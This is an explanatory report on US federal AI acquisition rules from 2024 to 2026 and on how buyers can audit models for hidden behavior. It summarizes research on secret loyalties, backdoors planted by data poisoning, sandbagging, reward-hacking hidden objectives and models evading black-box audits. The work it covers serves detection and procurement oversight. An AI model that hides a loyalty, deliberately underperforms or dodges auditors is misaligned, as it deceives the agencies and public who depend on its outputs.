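# US federal AI acquisition rules and vendor assurance, 2024 to 2026

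## How the federal government buys AI and what it can ask of a vendor

US federal agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems and services mostly from private companies, because those companies build most of the models. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for members of Congress. Federal use of AI reportedly more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued its first memorandum devoted to AI purchases. By late 2026 the government had added more memoranda, defense statutes and a standard contract clause for large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

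A language model learns its behavior in training, and a buyer cannot discover all of that behavior through ordinary use or by reading the surrounding software. The buyer therefore depends on vendor assurance, meaning the evidence and promises a seller gives that a product is what the seller says it is. How much assurance an agency can demand depends partly on the kind of legal instrument that supports the demand.

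### The instruments and whom they bind

Congress can ban a purchase outright or direct officials to set requirements for it. Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 bars the Defense Department from acquiring AI systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1513 of the act directs officials to develop security requirements for buying AI systems, but vendors have no obligations under it until officials write those requirements and put them into contracts.

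An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and OMB often issues memoranda to carry out such orders. Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 directed OMB to revise the Biden administration's two AI memoranda, and OMB replaced both that April (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025, *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*). One of the replacements, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025), known as M-25-22, is addressed to the heads of executive departments and agencies. In AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the entry *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* accordingly lists the memorandum as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

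A vendor must meet the terms of an OMB memorandum only if an agency writes them into the contract. OMB requires agencies to take some actions and only recommends others. Both administrations' memoranda exclude AI that forms part of a national security system, which 44 U.S.C. 3552 defines as a federal information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar functions.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the general rulebook for purchases by executive agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2024) explains that the FAR governs contractors indirectly, by requiring agencies to put certain clauses into their contracts. If an agency omits a required clause, a court may read it into the contract anyway. A court is unlikely to do the same for a term that appears only in an OMB memorandum.

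Agencies add their own supplements to the FAR, and two of them matter for AI. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) covers the Defense Department, the largest federal buyer, which accounted for $456 billion of roughly $759 billion in federal contracting in fiscal year 2023. The General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) is the supplement of the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, so a GSAR clause can apply to much more than GSA's own purchases. A supplement typically pairs the text of a clause with an instruction on when to use it. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of its AI clause, includes an instruction for contracting officers, who sign for the government, to insert the clause in solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities.

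Formally changing these regulations requires a published proposal and a public comment period. A class deviation is quicker because it lets an agency depart from its published acquisition regulation for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking. In June 2026, GSA published a draft of its AI clause and left open whether a deviation or a formal rule would follow (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It chose a deviation that fall. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the result as essentially policy until GSA rescinds it or codifies it through rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19. Contracting officers may decide whether to add it to existing contracts, so two agencies' older contracts for the same model may carry different terms.

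The whole FAR is going through a similar two-step process. After an April 2025 executive order called for an overhaul, agencies began working from deviations. In June 2026, OMB (2026) announced the first of three releases of proposed rules to make the changes permanent. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that some of the proposed revisions go farther than the deviations.

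Congress has authorized certain agencies to research and develop prototypes under other transaction agreements, which fall outside the FAR. GAO found agencies using these agreements to develop more advanced AI capabilities. Because the FAR's standard clauses do not automatically apply, both sides have more freedom, but the government must negotiate for any assurance it wants.

An authorization to operate is an agency official's formal decision, under security law rather than contract law, to accept the security risk of running an information system. The vendor supplies evidence about its security controls to support that decision. An agency that has signed a contract for a product may still be unable to use it without an authorization, which gives officials leverage over the vendor. Officials can use that leverage to ask about passwords, encryption and servers without also asking how a model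 was trained.

### From developer to agency

The company that signs a federal contract for AI is often not the developer that trained the model. A cloud company may host the model, an integrator builds it into a product, such as a tool for searching documents, and a reseller may hold the government contract and take the agency's order. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a large developer may also run the cloud and sell directly to agencies.

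Suppose an agency orders the document tool through the Federal Supply Schedule, GSA's catalog of preapproved vendors and established prices. The reseller signs the contract and knows the price and license terms. The integrator knows how its tool sends questions to the model, but only the developer knows what data the model was trained on and which employees could alter the training process. If the agency asks the reseller how the developer trained the model, it may get little more than the developer's public documentation.

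Contractors raised this difficulty when GSA drafted its clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial goods and services to the government, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or use a model but do not own or operate it. The coalition's members have an interest in lighter duties, but independent lawyers described the same gap. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* noted that an AI provider may have no contract with the government and may not even know that its model supports a federal contract.

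The usual remedy is flow-down, which requires the main contractor to bind its subcontractors to the same terms. Flow-down works if each company in the chain can get the next one to sign. A small integrator has little power to change a large developer's terms. It may never negotiate with the developer at all if it downloaded an open-weight model, since anyone can obtain that model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. GSA's June 2026 draft tried to fit the duties to the chain by defining four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), with separate terms for each. The final version dropped the four definitions, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a Wiley client alert.

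Some purchases involve fewer intermediaries between the AI developer and the government. In August 2025, GSA signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini under OneGov, its program of government-wide deals with technology companies. A year later, it had agreed to extend some OneGov deals and was working on new ones (Robles 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*). The Pentagon also signed agreements with four leading AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. A developer that deals directly with the government can at least answer questions about training firsthand.

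Federal policy also favors commercial products, which vendors already sell to the public. In 2025 the president ordered agencies to buy them wherever practicable. Commercial buying is faster, but the vendor has usually finished the model before any agency asks about it. If the developer did not keep records during training, they are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Many agencies also buy AI as a service, meaning the vendor runs the model and the agency receives its outputs, so the agency may never have a copy of the model to examine.

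Individual agencies can negotiate more than the standard clauses require, including terms on testing and data rights, but they have been poor at learning from one another. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA, and found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from those acquisitions. A contracting officer who negotiated useful testing rights with a vendor had no regular way to share the wording with others.

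### What a buyer may want to rule out

A model has training integrity if its developer trained it on the data and by the steps that the developer describes, without unauthorized or concealed changes. A hidden behavior is something that someone trained a model to do, always or under certain conditions, that the buyer has not been told about and that ordinary use does not reveal. A developer that plants a hidden behavior must leave it out of its description of the training, so the model also lacks training integrity. But a developer can also describe its training in good faith and be wrong, for instance if an employee or an outside attacker tampered with the data, and in that case the developer's honest promise does not protect the buyer.

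A hidden loyalty, which researchers often call a "secret loyalty", is a hidden behavior that serves a particular person, company or state. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls the favored party the principal and counts a loyalty as secret if operators, auditors and users do not know of it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organization Forethought, compares a model with a hidden loyalty to a human spy, who appears to do an ordinary job while pursuing someone else's agenda.

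*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, briefly mentions an example from intelligence analysis. An analyst gives a model several thousand documents and asks for the important findings. The model summarizes them accurately but omits material that would incriminate one company. The analyst is using the model because nobody has time to read all the documents, so the analyst is unlikely to notice the omission.

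The foundation distinguishes this kind of loyalty from a backdoor, which makes a model act covertly when a specific condition appears. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes the paper by Kwon and colleagues, draws the line less sharply. It describes secret loyalties as ranging from a response to one narrow trigger to a continuous judgment about when to help the principal, and from a single fixed action to whatever action the model selects. This matters to a buyer because a test for one forbidden action may miss a model that chooses its methods to suit the situation.

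What a tester can find depends on access. Black-box access, which an agency has when it subscribes to a chatbot, allows a tester only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal computations, and sometimes its training data and records. Anyone can examine the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer may have published neither the training data nor the code. Kwon and colleagues report that open-weight models can already be trained to have loyalties that black-box auditing does not detect, so a right to test is of little use unless the contract specifies the level of access.

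### Five questions for each rule

The same five questions apply to a memorandum, a statute and a contract clause.

1. What must the vendor disclose about training? Developers commonly publish a model card or system card, a document that summarizes a model's training, risks and test results. It is the developer's own account. Records of data sources, training steps and changes would let a buyer check that account against something.

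2. What must the vendor promise? A promise that a model contains no hidden loyalty puts the risk of error on the vendor. A promise of reasonable efforts puts much of that risk back on the agency, and a reseller may be able to offer nothing stronger about a model it did not train.

3. Who may test the model, and with what access? The tester could be the vendor, the agency or an outside party.

4. What happens when the model changes? Developers update models after a sale, sometimes without changing the product's name. Test results for one version are weak evidence about the next, so a buyer needs notice of changes and a chance to test again.

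5. What follows a breach? An agency might suspend use, end the contract or recover costs. All of these depend on someone discovering the breach, and a successful hidden behavior is one that nobody has discovered.

The third question involves a conflict of interest as well as a technical problem. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that executive agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state in AI models, but no comparable reason to look for loyalty to the executive branch itself. It adds that AI companies depend on that branch for contracts, chip export licenses and security authorizations, and may adjust their models to please it without any explicit request. The foundation therefore wants Congress to create an independent evaluator, perhaps within GAO. Its argument rests on incentives rather than a known case of an administration planting such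 a loyalty. The incentives are real, though, and a government right to test is not by itself an independent check on the government.

### Timeline, September 2024 to December 2026

Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* (2024) gives the earliest date, and Lawfare gives the date of OMB's memorandum on unbiased AI.

- September 24, 2024: OMB issues M-24-18, on acquiring AI responsibly.
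- December 23, 2024: The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 becomes law.
- January 23, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which directs OMB to revise its AI memoranda.
- April 3, 2025: OMB issues M-25-21, on agencies' use of AI.
- April 3, 2025: OMB issues M-25-22, on acquiring AI, and rescinds M-24-18.
- April 15, 2025: President Trump orders an overhaul of the FAR.
- July 23, 2025: Executive Order 14319 establishes the Unbiased AI Principles, two standards for language models: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.
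- December 11, 2025: OMB issues M-26-04, which applies those principles to federal purchases.
- December 18, 2025: The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 becomes law.
- February 1, 2026: A Defense Department class deviation revises its rules for buying information technology.
- March 2026: GSA releases a draft AI contract clause for comment.
- June 17, 2026: GSA publishes a revised draft in the Federal Register, with comments due by August 3.
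- June 23, 2026: The first proposed rules of the FAR overhaul open for comment.
- September 18, 2026: The second set of proposed FAR rules follows, with a final set expected before the end of the year.
- October 19, 2026: GSA's AI clause takes effect as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking still to come.
- November 6, 2026: Scheduled date for GSA to add the clause to its Federal Supply Schedule contracts.

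## What it takes to find a behavior hidden in a trained model

Researchers measure how well auditors can find hidden behaviors by training one into a model and asking someone else to look for it. The researchers know what the behavior is, so they can score the search. Nobody can score a search of a commercial model this way, since it may contain no hidden behavior. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026. Auditors had different kinds of access in them, so the results offer some idea of what an agency would gain by negotiating for more than a chat window.

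### Auditing games with human teams

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for much of the later work. The researchers trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose, and teams that did not know the objective investigated the model with varying access. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. According to the summary of results in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), tools that break a model's internal computations down into recognizable concepts could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

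All of the teams examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the experiment could not show how often a team would accuse an innocent model. This matters to an agency because a false accusation could make it lose a good product and face a lawsuit. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, therefore included innocent models in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they performed worse on tests than they could, and the other three were innocent. The team could also give any of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

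The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal computations for signs of deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and flagging all three that were not sandbagging. The probes indicated deception in one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

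The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. An agency that only wants the full performance it paid for could use the technique anyway, without determining whether the model was sandbagging. It would need the right to train the vendor's model, not just to test it.

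This game resembles the procurement problem more closely than most, because the team preparing the models acted like a developer trying to fool its evaluators. But Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those from an easier practice round, which they say is too few to estimate detection rates.

### Success rates by type of access

Human auditors are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had the agent investigate every model 16 times with each set of tools. One of the behaviors was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a government buyer would worry about. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was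 right.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its investigations. Its best result, 58.0 percent, came when it used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and had the target model continue raw text instead of answering as a chatbot. Researchers still call this black-box access, but people cannot do it in a normal chat window. An agency whose contract grants "black-box testing" without mentioning these methods may get only ordinary chat access.

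White-box tools helped less than one might expect. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models hardest to get a confession from. The tools often produced noisy results, and the agent wasted time on false leads. One technique meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have.

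One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI developer, and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behavior. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on that clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

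Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box techniques worked better than white-box tools, though both helped. They trained three kinds of simple model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. For two of the three, an auditor could uncover the secret more than 90 percent of the time by writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. A model that refuses to answer a question may not need to use its secret, so its computations at that moment may contain little trace of the secret. An auditor with the weights therefore still has to find the circumstances in which the hidden behavior occurs.

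Agencies may still need access to the weights despite these results. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and the sandbagging game supports this, since probes did better than prompting there. The rankings also depend on how researchers prepare their test models. Cywiński and colleagues reported that a flaw in their training data, which they later fixed, had made white-box tools look unrealistically effective in an earlier draft. The agent in *AuditBench* ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and a stronger agent might use the same tools better.

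### Looking for a hidden loyalty

To test hidden loyalty directly, Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favor a particular politician, but only in conversations with users whose extreme views would help that politician if acted on. In such conversations the models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

Five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty when auditors did not know the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of conversation brought it out. When auditors knew the name, the techniques succeeded between 0 and 17 percent of the time on the three models. Lamerton and Roger used only 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They did not try white-box tools, which might do better.

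A government auditor could guess some of the names, such as the developer, its chief executive and a few foreign governments. But the auditor must try each name in many circumstances, and Lamerton and Roger think an exhaustive search would take too many resources even for a moderately broad list. Leading questions can also make a model appear loyal when it hasn't been trained to be. When an automated auditor knew both the name and the circumstances, the smallest model appeared loyal in 70 percent of conversations before any such training. The auditor therefore needs a comparison, such as the same tests with other politicians' names or a copy of the model from before the suspect training. For a commercial model, usually only the developer has such a copy.

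The success of a black-box audit also depends on how much of the hidden behavior appears in the model's written reasoning, the intermediate text that many models produce before an answer. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent searched for biases planted in models for clinical use. It found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Its success without white-box tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the bias was explicitly mentioned in the models' reasoning, where 1 would be a perfect match. An agency loses this evidence if the vendor does not let it see the model's reasoning.

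### Inspecting the training data

An auditor who reads the training data does not have to guess what triggers a behavior, because the data may contain the examples that taught it. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read random samples of 100 training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5 percent of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. When about 3 percent did, one of the three conversations with the worst rating was planted. A single such discovery would justify a full investigation, so this worked much better than questioning the finished model. The screening was still far from complete, since a sample at the higher share would contain about 12 planted conversations and only five got the worst rating.

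A much smaller share can be enough to affect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked for every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack.

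The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. If an inspector divided that text into about 155 million passages, each as long as the average planted document, and read 10,000 of them at random, the chance of finding even one planted document would be less than 2 percent. Spot checks are therefore close to useless against this kind of attack. Someone has to screen all of the data automatically, and usually only the developer has all of it. Even then, Lamerton and Roger warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to prepare data that screening does not catch. The attacker also does not have to work for the developer, because much training data comes from public websites that outsiders can alter.

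The figure of 250 may not hold for more complex behaviors or for commercial models. Producing gibberish is a very simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex ones require more data. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied took far more examples to teach than a simple response to a fixed phrase, so a real hidden loyalty might leave more for an inspector to find. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested was also small compared with leading commercial products, and they did not test whether the behavior would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean data weakened a planted behavior, but work from 2024 found that some trained-in behaviors survive safety training.

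### Evidence that developers do not publish

Developers know more about their models than they publish, and the unpublished part can change an outsider's conclusions. In its *Risk Report* (2026), released publicly in redacted form, Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low. Much of the report concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low comes closest to the concern about planted loyalties, and it takes up less than a page of the public version.

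METR, an independent evaluation group, read the internal version of the misalignment section in Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency that read only the public version would have overestimated that monitoring.

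Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and did not examine the models or training records. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

METR got more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared the private report and extensive other unpublished data. The evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public can check little of the reasoning. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. An agency that relies on such a published review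 is trusting the evaluator's judgment. To check that judgment, the agency would need its own right to see the evidence under a confidentiality agreement.

Auditors also need a specific claim to check, which more access alone would not give them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but contracts have the same problem. A clause that requires "an independent audit" means little unless it states the claim to be checked.

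### What each kind of evidence can support

For a buyer worried about hidden behavior, a model card is the weakest evidence. It records the developer's statements, and the agency may be able to hold the vendor to them if they turn out to be false. Its good test scores do not add much because, as Cotra points out, it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's conduct in general or only taught it to do well on the tests.

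A clean black-box test is somewhat better. It supports the conclusion that one version of the model did not show a behavior under the conditions the auditor tried. This is useful for behaviors that appear often, such as the flattery and self-promotion that the agent in *AuditBench* reliably noticed through ordinary chat. A clean result is very little evidence against a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances, because Lamerton and Roger's models passed the same kind of test. The evidence is stronger if the auditor tested for particular suspects, compared the results with those of a similar model and could use functions beyond ordinary chat.

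A training record can support a claim about training integrity, which testing the finished model cannot do directly. An auditor who has the complete data and a log of every training step and change can screen for planted examples and ask who added them. But the record usually comes from the developer, and a dishonest developer could remove the incriminating parts first. The screening experiments used genuine data, so they do not show whether an auditor would notice a doctored record. Logs created automatically during training, which employees cannot edit afterwards, would deserve more trust than an account written for the buyer.

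White-box access is the strongest of the four if it includes the training data and records as well as the weights. An auditor can then follow up a suspicious document by testing the model, or trace a suspicious answer back to the data. The weights alone add less, judging by the mixed results of white-box tools so far. Even with full access, a failed search shows only that skilled people found nothing in the time they had and with the tools they used. The agency would also have to confirm that the weights it examined belong to the model it is using, which is difficult when the vendor runs the model on its own servers.

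## The general acquisition memoranda: M-24-18 and its replacement M-25-22

OMB has issued two general memoranda on buying AI. The Biden administration's M-24-18 is dated September 24, 2024, and was released on October 3 with a White House fact sheet, *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). The Trump administration's M-25-22 replaced it on April 3, 2025. In both, OMB told agencies what to put in their contracts and tried to keep them from becoming dependent on one vendor. The memoranda differ most on training, because M-24-18 advised agencies to find out how a developer had trained a model and to obtain training records, while M-25-22 concentrates on whether the product works.

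The training provisions of M-24-18 hardly had time to affect a purchase, so the two memoranda can be compared by their text but hardly by their results. The full text in AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024) gives two start dates. Agencies had to bring contracts for high-risk uses into line by December 1, 2024. For other contracts, the memorandum applied to solicitations (requests for offers) issued at least 180 days after its date, and to renewals after that point. The 180 days ended on March 23, 2025, eleven days before M-25-22 rescinded the memorandum. GAO dates the rescission earlier, to an executive order of January 2025.

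Both memoranda mix duties with advice. "Must" binds the agency, "should" states an expectation, and "encouraged" or "may" leaves the choice to the agency. OMB also uses "must consider", which obliges officials to think about a requirement but not to impose it.

### Training records and model integrity in M-24-18

The passage that bears most directly on training integrity was part of the guidance on cybersecurity, and it was not limited to high-risk uses. In OMB's *M-24-18* (2024), agencies should have contract terms that help them obtain any documentation and access they need to understand how a developer trained a model, and to understand the model's integrity. OMB suggested several ways to do this:

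- Agencies may consider requesting training logs for models delivered to the government. The logs would include evidence of data sources, data cleaning and training settings, so that someone could reproduce or verify the training.
- Vendors should, where practicable, provide detailed documentation of the training procedure to demonstrate the model's authenticity, provenance and security.
- Trained model "artifacts" should be available for the agency to evaluate. The word could cover a model's weights, but OMB did not define it.

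An agency that followed all of this advice would have had training records to compare with the model, which is much better evidence than a model card. But every item was optional, and the suggestion about logs covered only models "delivered to the government". A vendor could argue that an agency with a chatbot subscription never receives a model. Few agencies could afford to repeat the training of a large commercial model, so most would have had to check the logs for gaps and suspicious changes instead.

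OMB mentioned data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in training data, as a risk when a vendor trains a model on agency data. Agencies should set baseline expectations for such training. However, most of a commercial model's training happens before any agency is involved, and Souly and colleagues planted the 250 documents in their experiment at that earlier stage. OMB did not mention backdoors or hidden loyalties.

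One related provision required contracts to address how the vendor would comply with federal policy when it collected, labeled, filtered and stored data, and to identify levels of access to the data and the associated responsibilities. A record of who could alter training data would help an investigator who suspected an employee of tampering. But OMB wrote the provision to secure compliance with existing data policies, and a vendor could have satisfied it by describing its procedures without showing that anyone had followed them.

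### Stricter terms for high-risk uses

M-24-18 had additional rules for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, categories OMB had defined in M-24-10, a companion memorandum on agencies' use of AI. Agencies had to follow these rules in new contracts for such uses and update existing contracts to comply. An agency that could not carry out the required risk practices had to stop using the system unless it had a waiver.

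Agencies had to obtain the information they needed to monitor a system's performance and comply with M-24-10. They also had to consider demanding eight kinds of information. One covered the source, provenance, selection and quality of the training data, and any filters the developer had applied. Another covered the underlying model's version, capabilities and safeguards, but only as far as the vendor knew them. OMB noted that the right demands could depend on whether the vendor had developed the system or only deployed it. A reseller could therefore have complied while knowing very little about the model.

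Contracts had to give agencies enough access and time to run any required tests in real-world conditions, including tests by outsiders working for the agency. An agency could instead let the vendor run the tests and report the results, where practicable in enough detail for someone else to verify them. Contracts also had to specify the vendor's own testing procedures and how often it would carry them out.

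To the greatest extent practicable, agencies had to require vendors to report serious AI incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, or within another timely period suited to its severity. Each agency would decide what counted as serious. If an agency's definition covered tampering, an honest developer that discovered an employee's tampering months after a sale might have had to warn the agency within days. A developer that had itself planted a hidden behavior would not want to report it.

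The rules on updates were less strict. For all purchases, agencies should require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components. For high-risk uses, they should consider requiring a new version to meet performance standards before the vendor deployed it, or requiring the vendor to return to the previous version if the new one failed.

### General-use generative AI

The strongest disclosure duties in M-24-18 applied to what OMB called "general use enterprise-wide generative AI", meaning generative systems that an agency bought for purposes too broad to define in advance and made available in more than one part of the organization. A department-wide chatbot is one example.

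According to the text in AGORA, agencies buying such a system had to require the vendor to document how the developer trained and evaluated it, including relevant information about the data, the workers who prepared it, the computing power and the model's architecture. The documentation also had to cover tests before and after release and red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. The vendor had to include relevant results from outside red teams and describe what it had done about any problems. An agency had to be able to follow the reasoning behind the conclusions and, where appropriate and practicable, reproduce the results.

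OMB said agencies should decide which risks the documentation covered, and encouraged them to include nine. These included information about chemical and biological weapons, false statements, privacy, copyright and toxic content, but not concealed behavior or tampering with training. An agency could have added those two, but a contracting officer who copied OMB's list would have received many test results that did not address them. A vendor could probably have met much of the documentation requirement with a longer version of its system card.

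### Scope and start date of M-25-22

M-25-22 covers AI systems and services acquired by or on behalf of agencies. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend an older contract after that date. It does not cover other older contracts, whereas M-24-18 applied to existing contracts for high-risk uses.

OMB exempts intelligence agencies entirely, and exempts other agencies when they buy AI as a component of a national security system. It also excludes AI bought for most research and AI that a contractor uses incidentally while doing other work, although agencies must consider whether to ask contractors to disclose incidental use. OMB's rules therefore don't cover many of the settings where a foreign government would most want an AI system to have a hidden loyalty.

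The memorandum also excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. Agencies consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial functions other than AI. OMB gives the example of an ordinary word processor that uses AI to suggest text and correct grammar, which would probably be exempt. Word-processing software that people use mainly for its AI would probably not be. The memorandum could therefore apply to a language model used as a chatbot but not to the same model inside an office program, although a behavior hidden in the model's weights could affect both products.

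M-25-22 replaced the rights and safety categories with a single category, "high-impact AI", as defined in M-25-21, OMB's 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI. AI is high-impact if its output is the main basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, access to services, health or safety, or on critical infrastructure or strategic assets. According to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*, the practices that M-25-21 requires for such uses include testing before deployment, assessing impact, providing human oversight and ending the use of AI that does not comply. Agencies must publicly report any waivers.

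Vendors encounter these practices through their contracts, which must ensure compliance. When practicable, an agency must state in its solicitation that a use is or may become high-impact. It must also inform vendors of "reasonable transparency and documentation requirements". For example, OMB says agencies should require enough descriptive information to complete the impact assessment. OMB does not specify training records, so each agency has to decide whether "enough" includes them.

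A hidden loyalty could do harm in some uses that may not count as high-impact. For example, an official at a civilian agency might use a model to summarize thousands of public comments on a proposed rule, then read the summary, consult colleagues and make the decision. The agency could reasonably conclude that the model's output is not the main basis for that decision, even if the model left out every comment that criticized one company.

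### The preference for American-made AI

Unlike M-24-18, M-25-22 declares a policy of buying American and of maximizing the use of AI products and services "developed and produced in the United States", consistent with applicable law. OMB does not define the phrase or set a minimum share of domestic work. The memorandum also does not explain how an agency should classify, for example, a foreign open-weight model that a company trains further in the United States and sells.

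The preference for American AI could reduce the chance that an agency buys a system that a foreign developer has made loyal to its own government. It does little to guard against a system's loyalty to an American developer, or against poisoned documents that an American developer collected from the public internet. It also does not require the vendor to produce any evidence about training.

### Testing and contract terms under M-25-22

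The most detailed requirements for vendors are in section 4(d), on selecting a vendor and awarding the contract. Before choosing a vendor, agencies must test proposed products to the greatest extent practicable to understand their capabilities and limitations. They should consider creating a testing environment on government networks. A vendor that installed its model there would give up some control over the test, though the agency would not necessarily gain the right to examine the weights.

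Contracts must also let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, perhaps every three or six months. An agency that conducts an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to this data, which should resemble the data in actual use as closely as possible. Vendors must provide the access and time needed for the evaluation. OMB does not specify black-box or white-box access, so an agency that wants to examine weights or training records should negotiate for them explicitly. Otherwise a vendor can argue that ordinary use of the product is enough to measure its performance.

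Agencies may let the vendor do the testing when that is most appropriate. They must then monitor the process closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Vendor testing saves money and helps agencies with few technical staff. But when the concern is that the developer planted a behavior, it leaves the testing to the party under suspicion.

Under M-25-22, contracts must describe the vendor's examination, testing and validation procedures. They must not stop an agency from internally disclosing how the vendor tests its product or what the tests found. M-24-18 protected disclosure of the agency's own test methods and results, without the word "internally". The newer wording is broader because it covers the vendor's methods, but narrower because it does not protect publication.

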